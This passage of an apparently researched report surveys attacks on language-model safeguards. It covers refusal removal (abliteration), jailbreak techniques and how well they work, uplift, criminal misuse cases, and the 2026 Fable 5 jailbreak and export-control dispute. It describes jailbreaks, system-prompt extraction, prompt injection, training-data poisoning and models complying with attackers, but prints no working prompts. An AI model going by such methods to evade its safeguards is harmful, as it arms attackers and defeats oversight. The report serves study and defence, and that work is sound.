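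Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove a model's refusals without sacrificing its ability. The evidence is that only 0.6% of the altered models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. But a fluent answer can still be wrong, and the test measured whether a model complied, not whether its help would have worked. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, warns that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently.

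### Side effects on ordinary decisions

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), the independent researcher Fafuła looked for side effects in a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and had to bet on whether a share would rise or fall. Fafuła asked each model about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, five times per company every week for 18 weeks.

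The experiment compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with an altered version of each. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, 21,600 in all, from identical instructions and analysts' notes. The originals never refused, so any difference between an original and its altered version had to come from something other than refusals that the alteration had changed.

Both altered models bet on a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their justifications were longer and contained fewer words of doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

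The optimism did not make the altered models better investors. The altered Gemma gained in weeks when the market rose and lost when it fell. Qwen's altered version followed instructions as well as the original did, so the alteration had not simply made the models worse at following instructions.

The optimism is the most reliable result because Fafuła had predicted it in writing before the main run. Another prediction about very low confidence failed because almost no answers fell in that range. The word list for measuring doubt was not ready until after the run had begun, so Fafuła treats that result as exploratory.

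The experiment covered only one task and two kinds of model, both altered by the same person. It also didn't test a model with an equally large change that left refusals intact, so the optimism could result from losing refusals or from almost any disturbance to the model's parameters.

The result still matters for people who use altered models as research tools, for example to learn what a model could do if it never refused, or to play an attacker in a simulation. If they treat the altered version as the original minus its refusals, they could mistake a change in its general outlook for an effect of the missing safeguards. The simplest precaution is to run both versions on some harmless tasks first.

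Researchers should also check the files that come with an altered model. The altered version of Gemma came with an outdated conversation template, which garbled Fafuła's instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. An earlier trial had compared models compressed with different software, and the clean experiment overturned its main finding. Other studies of altered models may contain similar unnoticed mistakes.

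### Why people want them, and why others object

Users complain that ordinary models refuse harmless requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, also objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what a model may say. Weidmann told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

People who handle confidential material have another reason to avoid commercial models, because they can run an open model on their own machines. Hugging Face needed to do this in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on the company's site, Boudier (2026) says the security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which did not work. ThreatDown explains that the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

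The team switched to an open model, which Fortune (2026) describes as Chinese, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data in-house. The episode is a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one for removing refusals, because the team got help from an unaltered model.

Altered models have other legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. The police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, according to Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. Guézennec, who teaches courses on AI, asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question so that students can see what safety training does.

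Critics object that nobody can monitor how people use a model that runs offline, and that altered models are easy for novices to use. Schwartz says that removing refusals once required a senior employee at a leading AI company, but that anybody with a $400 laptop can now do it. Hunter worries most about isolated people, because some altered models cheerfully encourage violent plans.

Evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a forum user who wanted help with scam calls. 10a Labs looked more systematically and found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, but its definition covers any content that exploits the absence of safeguards, as well as hacking and fraud. The applications averaged about seven stars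 each, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub, so most probably have few users.

The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but he is concerned that Hugging Face supplies the altered models ready-made to everyone else. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, would prefer that people could customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

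### What Hugging Face and the model makers have done

Hugging Face does not ban altered models as such. Its rules as of May 2026, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), ban content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can also remove models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for doing so. An uploader can't tell from these rules whether removing a model's refusals counts as designing it for crime.

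Enforcement in 2026 has been patchy. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The altered version's name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered version, behind a page where users must accept conditions, and that other uploaders were advertising similar models. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one, but it seems to have been responding more to the provocative name than to the model's danger.

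Removing an original model does little if other people have already copied it. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so a site could remove far more by acting against those accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. But another mostly compresses ordinary models, which a ban would also remove. New accounts could also take over the work, much of which is automated.

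Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the applications that run on its own site. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* covers image-editing Spaces, some of which could undress people in photographs. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual images of people without their consent, but only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderating their output. People running models offline therefore only partly explains the poor enforcement.

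A change of owner may affect the policy. Nvidia, the chip company, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Hale, *'The planets aligned'*, 2026). Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date and lists a promise that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. Taken literally, the promise would leave little room to remove altered models, but Nvidia probably meant it to reassure its competitors and their customers. Weidmann is working to keep the automated tool available if hosting sites turn against altered models.

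Deleting altered copies achieves less when the original has weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, though they also say that the model's abilities can help defenders. An altered GLM-5.3 is somewhat more convenient for an attacker, but the ordinary version is already easy to misuse.

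Few developers report how their open models behave after someone alters them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. Testing altered models can be simple. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compared original and altered versions of 20 models on 100 harmful and harmless prompts to see which kinds of safety training survived.

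### Safeguards that survive alteration, and ways to track models

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training text. A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon can give little help with one, even after its refusals are removed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and that one method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. However, another team's filter did not work on gpt-oss.

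Filtering training data seems to have a lasting effect when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it targets a behavior such as refusing. It is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also fails if somebody supplies the missing information. In one experiment, a model trained without information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

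Other researchers train a finished model to resist later changes. Developers often report that these defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other teams attacked them, the best held out for only several hundred training steps. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it, so this approach currently delays attackers at most.

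Casper and colleagues also describe ways to track altered models. A maker can build a watermark into a model's parameters, which would identify a copy even if it is renamed. Researchers can also compare the parameters of different models to work out which were derived from which, or to test whether two were trained independently. These methods could find the unlabelled models and near-duplicates that keyword searches handle badly, and help a hosting site decide what to review, but they would not reveal who is running a copy offline.

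Tracking also happens too late for a maker to recall a dangerous model, so Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. A maker could first give a limited group access, watch how they use the model, and change the safeguards before publishing the parameters. This works only if the maker is willing to cancel the open release when the trial goes badly.

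## Whether publishing an attack does more harm than good

Someone who finds a working attack on a model can post it, report it privately or keep it quiet. The case against posting it rests on four claims:

1. Attackers would not soon have found the method themselves.
2. The method gives them real help, beyond what they can get elsewhere.
3. They can use it before defenders respond.
4. A private report would have led to a fix.

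Publication does little harm if attackers already have the method, gain little from it or cannot use it in time. If private reports don't lead to a fix, publication may be worth some harm because it is the only way to get one. Supporters of publication argue that companies do ignore private reports, that defenders learn from shared attacks, and that secrecy hides a product's weaknesses from the people who rely on it.

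### What uplift measures

Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools and sources give. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, treats uplift as the difference between the harm done with AI and the harm done without it. The company's investigators look at how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

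The uplift from a published jailbreak is usually smaller than the uplift from the model it unlocks. In a hypothetical case, an attacker can answer 40% of a set of technical questions with a search engine, 55% with an openly shared model with its refusals removed, and 60% with a jailbroken commercial model. The commercial model's uplift over the search engine is 20 percentage points, but the jailbreak adds only 5 points to what the attacker could already do with the open model, and nothing if an older jailbreak still works.

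Real numbers of this kind are scarce. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help from an internet search. A company can see what people did with its model but not what they would have managed without it, so the uplift figures in misuse reports are mostly investigators' judgements.

### How easily attackers find their own methods

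Most of the attackers whose records have come to light did not need a clever jailbreak. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, collected logs of prompts that AI tools had left on attackers' computers and found no sophisticated techniques for getting past safeguards. Falsely claiming to have permission was usually enough, across models and platforms.

The people who left these logs behind were careless, and more careful attackers may use better methods. But a well-funded group can search for those methods itself. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

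Criminals also start looking for weaknesses as soon as a model comes out. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that on 10 June 2026, one day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Nobody has verified the claim, so it is better evidence that people were interested in attacking the model than that this attack worked.

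Attackers are least likely to find a method soon when the target is very well defended. Testers spent about a working year's worth of hours finding one serious hole in Anthropic's newer classifiers. Publishing such a method would save an attacker a lot of work. The method might also work against other systems, as attacks on the strongest model in the hidden-instruction contest often did. By contrast, attackers would learn almost nothing new from one more variation on a familiar role-play prompt.

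### How useful jailbroken answers are

Many early jailbreaks produced useless answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. The full answers Souly and colleagues obtained contained no usable information about explosives.

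The team then tested 17 jailbreaks from social media, a public jailbreak site and research papers. Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers on how much each helped with the forbidden request. A common automatic test, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, overrated the answers by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's own judge, which gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are, overrated them by only 0.01.

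Researchers still get very different results depending on which judge they use to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models. A translation attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal-phrase test, but 2.7% according to a language model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring rules. In 31 of 50 final answers, one of the models had only translated the request back into English, which is plainly not help. No people rated the answers, so the study can't establish which judge was most accurate overall.

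Nikolić and colleagues measured the quality of jailbroken answers more directly by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. They call the lost accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and *J* is the share that the jailbroken model answers correctly among those it does not refuse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks removed up to 92% of the model's accuracy and others almost none, even when they were equally good at getting past refusals.

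An attacker who used an elaborate jailbreak often got a much worse model, which was somewhat reassuring but is less so now. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests. The team expects later models to lose even less.

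Anthropic's classifiers also blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time. Some that disguised requests with complex ciphers got through more often, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, avoided this trade-off. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three models, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%.

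Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might, so their estimate of the loss is deliberately low. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than carrying out a project. In a preliminary test on a task for an AI agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Even so, they advise companies not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe. For the best models, the remaining doubt about uplift is mostly about how much a capable model adds to other sources, and much less about whether a jailbreak reduces its capability.

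### What records of misuse show

The clearest evidence that criminals use openly shared work comes from studies of altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports 32 listings on three underground forums that named 61 uncensored models. Twenty listings advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private chatbot from open models instead of paying for a criminal service.

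The same researchers found 52 web applications that ran on such models. Of these applications, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users. It had renamed two openly shared models to hide where they came from, and it reportedly offered prompts associated with child sexual abuse.

However, hobbyists didn't make all the models in the study. The researchers call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, which includes ordinary models that never had safety training. For example, the criminal chatbot WormGPT was said to run on GPT-J-6B, a model released by the research group EleutherAI. The listings show that criminals value open models that don't refuse requests, but only some of those models had their refusals deliberately removed.

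A 2026 case shows how quickly a jailbreak tutorial can turn into a product. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim. On 13 March, Trim used a cybercrime forum to share six methods for getting Claude Opus to write malware. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the date as 31 March. On 21 June, Trim returned with a tool that scans websites for vulnerabilities, offering free access to the first 50 testers and asking for partners to help make money from it.

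The tool used Claude Opus 4.8 with a modified system prompt, which Trim said came from a leaked Fable 5 configuration. Maor does not identify who leaked it or where Trim learned the six methods, so the case is not evidence that a hobbyist's published jailbreak contributed. Trim also suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run a copy of the open model GLM-5 with its refusals removed. That copy may well have been a public upload, but Maor does not trace its origin.

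Maor considers the leaked prompt enormously significant because attackers can study the exact wording of the rules and work around them. This is probably overstated, since Anthropic also relies on safety training and separate classifiers. How much the tool helps attackers is also uncertain, because it includes 14 conventional scanning tools and Maor reports no victims and no measure of what Claude added. Earlier criminal tools have a similarly unclear history. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* covers two that researchers traced to models from xAI and Mistral, but the tracing does not show who worked out how to misuse those models.

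In logs that Talos collected, one attacker gave up on a model that refused a task and switched to an uncensored model, which did it. Talos names neither the uncensored model nor its maker. In another case, a person with little programming knowledge got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, apparently to run on nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The attacker used only a cover story about testing a home network, and the model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool.

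One of these cases clearly used published research, but the research was about ordinary software. An operator had AI gather public research on a web vulnerability called React2Shell and expand the demonstration code into a system for stealing passwords. The case is relevant to jailbreaks because AI makes it easier to turn any published example into a working attack.

Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps in which over 4,700 Claude personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while the apps claimed that everyone on them was human. The operators used instructions that looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no new technique. In another case, a researcher planned experiments on an avian flu virus with enhanced pandemic potential. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, because its classifiers had led the researcher to use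 older and weaker models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a larger set of records with less detail about each case, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their scores cover the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage, but not where any jailbreak came from, so the increase is not evidence for or against publishing attacks.

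Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), whereas Talos concluded that skill largely determined what attackers achieved. Both can be right, because Guru and colleagues scored what people asked the model to do and the harm that might follow, while Talos looked at the tools attackers ended up with. Novices' tools were limited and hard for them to improve. A published jailbreak may let a novice ask for the same things as an expert without giving them the knowledge to use the answers well.

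Openly shared models appear in these records much more clearly than published prompts do, perhaps partly because models are easier to trace. An application's settings or network traffic can reveal which model it runs, but a prompt copied from a forum looks just like one the attacker wrote.

### Whether a fix comes in time

Attackers can move faster than most companies can test a fix. Anthropic describes a criminal who obtained access keys by planting instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. If many products share a flaw, as they do with prompt injection, publishing a working example exposes all of them, including those whose makers nobody has warned.

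Jailbreaks of a single commercial model are easier to stop, at least for a while, because its maker can update it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2023. The maker of an open model can't update altered copies of it.

A company may also know about an attack for some time and still not stop it. Researchers described Boundary Point Jailbreaking earlier in 2026, and it still got past Anthropic's latest classifiers when Zhu and colleagues tested it. They tested only the classifiers, so the company's other defences, such as account monitoring, might have caught someone using it. But the example weakens both the claim that a private report would have led to a fix and the claim that publicity forces one.

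There is little evidence on how companies treat private reports. Chowdhury's complaint that companies fixed flaws haphazardly dates from 2023. Companies have opened formal channels since then, including Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but that doesn't show how often a report leads to a fix. Figures on how many reports each company received, how many it accepted and how many led to fixes would help to settle the matter.

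*Consiglieres in the Shadow* provides a partial public record of one private disclosure. Its researchers told Hugging Face and five smaller hosting sites about the uncensored models they had found. The paper reports that two of the smaller sites, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements. OpenCSG hosted 2,473 of the models and WiseModel hosted one. The paper mentions no such promise from Hugging Face, where all the models had come from.

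### What defenders and the public gain

Defenders have repeatedly used work that outsiders published. Souly and colleagues took about a tenth of their 313 test questions from the collection that Shen and colleagues had assembled with their jailbreak study. Few of the 17 jailbreaks they tried worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so they had too few truly harmful answers to check the test's judge. They improved the test by getting more of these answers from Dolphin, an openly shared model with its safety training removed.

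Attacks reported privately can still be used in research. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested included some that outsiders had submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty. The public learned how little the best attacks reduce a model's ability, and the outsiders did not have to post their prompts first. However, people outside the company would find it hard to repeat the experiment with the same submissions.

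Keeping attacks private can also leave developers vulnerable to attacks that their competitors have already seen. In the hidden-instruction contest, for example, companies did not receive the attacks on their competitors' closed models. The two government institutes that hold the full set of attacks could warn everyone affected without publishing it.

A product's users can learn that it is weak without seeing a working attack. Gray Swan's tracker publishes success rates for dozens of models but keeps the attacks private. Readers then have to trust whoever did the counting, and counts can differ widely. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the success rate that one judge reported for the translation attack was about 35 times another's. There is also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so a company and a hobbyist can describe the same flaw in very different terms.

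### Forms of release compared

People who publish an attack can choose how much to reveal. A summary describes the weakness and how often the attack worked. Redacted examples show part of a prompt or answer, and full prompts let anyone repeat the attack. A dataset contains many attacks, and code can produce new ones. If a corrupted model is released, people can use it without carrying out an attack themselves.

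| What is released | Risk | Scientific value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Low, unless the idea alone is enough to rebuild the attack | Limited, because others can't check the result | Gray Swan's success rates |
| Redacted examples | Low to moderate | Often poor, because the missing part may show that the attack failed | The shortened answer about explosives |
| Full prompts | Moderate to high until a fix arrives | High | Trim's tutorial, on a criminal forum |
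| Dataset | Higher, because some attacks will probably survive a fix | High, for comparing models and training defences | The full hidden-instruction data, which only two government institutes received |
| Code | High if it makes attacks or altered models, low if it only runs tests | High, because others can repeat and extend the work | Scripts for removing refusals |
| Corrupted model | Permanent once people copy it, but dependent on what the model can do | High, for studying how the behaviour arises | Small models trained on bad medical advice |

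Redaction can mislead readers, even though it seems like a sensible compromise. In the Scots Gaelic example, readers saw the alarming beginning of an answer and could not tell that the attack gave no real help. An independent expert who reads the full answers and reports on their quality would protect the public better than a partly hidden screenshot.

The hidden-instruction contest's organisers published the testing software but few of the attacks. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, they will run the full benchmark for others on request. Other researchers can therefore compare a new model with the old ones, though they can't inspect every attack behind the score.

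People who study emergent misalignment have generally released more, including training data, code and small models that already show the effect. This helped others find faults in the research. The risk was fairly low because the training examples made the models behave badly without teaching them anything especially dangerous, and small models can give an attacker only modest help.

Code for removing refusals is different because each new user can apply it to a more capable model. For 180 of 548 abliterated models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the makers named the script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. About a third of the uncensored models the study found on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites, so deleting the original page would not withdraw them.

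The same researchers planned to publish a catalogue of the uncensored models and the applications that use them. The catalogue would help hosting sites and let others check the classifications, but it would also make such models easier to find for anyone looking for one. The researchers argue that the benefits substantially outweigh the small added risk. That is plausible for models already advertised as uncensored, but less so for models that nobody could have found by searching for "uncensored".

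Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing jailbreaks on questions whose answers are safe to publish. Nikolić and colleagues released tests in which the "forbidden" questions are ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice biology. Souly and colleagues chose questions for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that a model's answers would not spread dangerous knowledge. Both sets let others measure a jailbreak properly, but harmless questions can't show how much a model would help with a real weapon.

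For a new attack on a well-defended commercial model, it is probably best to first publish a general description and an independently checked success rate, and send the full prompts to the affected companies. The case for publishing the prompts is stronger when the attack is already common, when it no longer works, or when the company has had a fair chance to fix it and has done nothing.

### Published attacks as training data

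An attack posted online may become part of a later model's training data. The model might then learn to comply with similar requests. It might also learn to recognise the particular attacks in a public test, which would raise its score without making it safer in general. Gray Swan keeps its 2025 contest attacks private for this last reason.

There is good evidence that people deliberately train models on harmful material that others have published. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 398 datasets with harmful content that people had used to make uncensored models. Of these, 28 came from online platforms such as Reddit and role-play forums, and 55 from the output of language models, including 11 whose listed source was an uncensored model. One corrupted model's answers can therefore help corrupt another, but in these cases somebody chose the data for that purpose.

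The evidence for accidental harm is much weaker. Researchers designed the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment to plant a hidden trigger, so the result does not show whether ordinary posts cause harm by accident. A forum post about a jailbreak gives a model a less consistent pattern to learn, particularly if the replies complain that the jailbreak doesn't work. Such posts might even help a developer teach a model to recognise attacks. A fair test would train two small models on the same text, add published jailbreaks for only one of them, and compare how often each refuses.

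People who publish attack data can put it behind a login or in an encrypted file, and add an unusual string of characters that developers can use to filter out copies. These precautions take little effort and should reduce accidental collection. They won't stop people who want the data for fine-tuning, because they can log in and delete the string.

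## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, worldwide for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, and within two days Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. Researchers at Amazon separately reported a way around its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of Amazon's report, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

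Officials, security experts and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the findings were, and the industry had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft rating scale within days of the models' return.

### Pliny's claim in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, the public version, passed sensitive requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers inside and outside the company had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

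Pliny said on X that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information from Fable 5 on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny's evidence was screenshots and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which it said is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. After examining the examples, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

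The answers from the wrong model may have an innocent explanation. The system switches to Opus 4.8 on sensitive subjects, so a jailbreaker could collect answers from Opus while believing they came from Fable 5. SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic thought had written the answers. Only Anthropic could check its usage records, so outsiders had to trust its account.

The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. Getting a model to continue after it has refused is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the answer turns out to be harmless. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon. By 30 June Anthropic was using the term more broadly, and it classed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. This position is easier to defend than a flat denial, because it allows that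 Pliny may have found something.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon's findings reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call between the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House, according to Kahn (2026) in *'Fix this code'*. It was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the two models. US law treats giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company shut off both models for everyone.

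On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

Some accounts do not clearly separate Pliny's claim from Amazon's report. CyberScoop writes that reports from Amazon "and another cybersecurity researcher" had alarmed the administration, but does not name the researcher. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the bypass as an established fact, and a reader's comment below it credits Pliny. Anthropic and Kahn trace the controls to Amazon's report alone. Pliny's post may have added to the alarm, but there is no good evidence that a hobbyist took Fable 5 offline.

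### Routine code repair or a dangerous bypass

The behaviour Amazon reported was routine code repair. To repair a program, a model must first find its faults, and an attacker could use the same ability to look for weaknesses. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get around the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, thought this was a serious misjudgement. She helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, which she did not consider a bypass, and that repairing code and checking the repair was the most valuable thing AI could do for defenders.

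Moussouris had also seen export controls go wrong. In 2013 an international agreement added controls on "intrusion software" that were so broadly worded that they accidentally covered people reporting flaws or responding to attacks. She later served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", since other American models and the Chinese model Kimi could review code in much the same way. CyberScoop adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar abilities.

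Fewer experts had examined the evidence than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and acknowledged that her colleagues had not. The signatories were well placed to say what other models could do, but they could not independently check Amazon's findings.

To investigate that question, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce that demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

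This is strong evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have gotten Fable 5 to do. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. A weaker model could match Fable 5 on that code and still miss flaws that only the best human experts can find. A better test would have used the same technique on harder, unfamiliar code to see whether Fable 5 outperformed weaker models.

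The government and its critics also measured risk differently. The signatories asked how much Fable 5 added to the tools attackers already had. Someone who thinks those tools are already too dangerous may want to restrict the next one even if it adds little, but that argument would support rules for every company's models, not just Anthropic's.

Politics made it harder to find an assessor whom both sides trusted. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an anonymous source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have contributed to the controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision to impose them. Neither suspicion settles the technical question, but both sides could have argued about it more specifically if there had been a published method for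 rating jailbreaks.

### What it took to lift the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it lets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 notifies the user when this happens. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier handles variations.

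The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic does not say by how much. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to stop the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, and that other American companies would feel pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

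She correctly predicted that defenders would lose out, but her claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" looks too strong if the classifier works as Anthropic reports. How much defenders lose depends on how often the classifier interrupts them and how much worse Opus 4.8 is at the same work. Figures for both would be more useful than another count of blocked attacks.

Anthropic described Amazon's finding as routine defensive work, so it accepted more false alarms to block something it did not consider dangerous. It also says that researchers from CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own researchers considered very strong.

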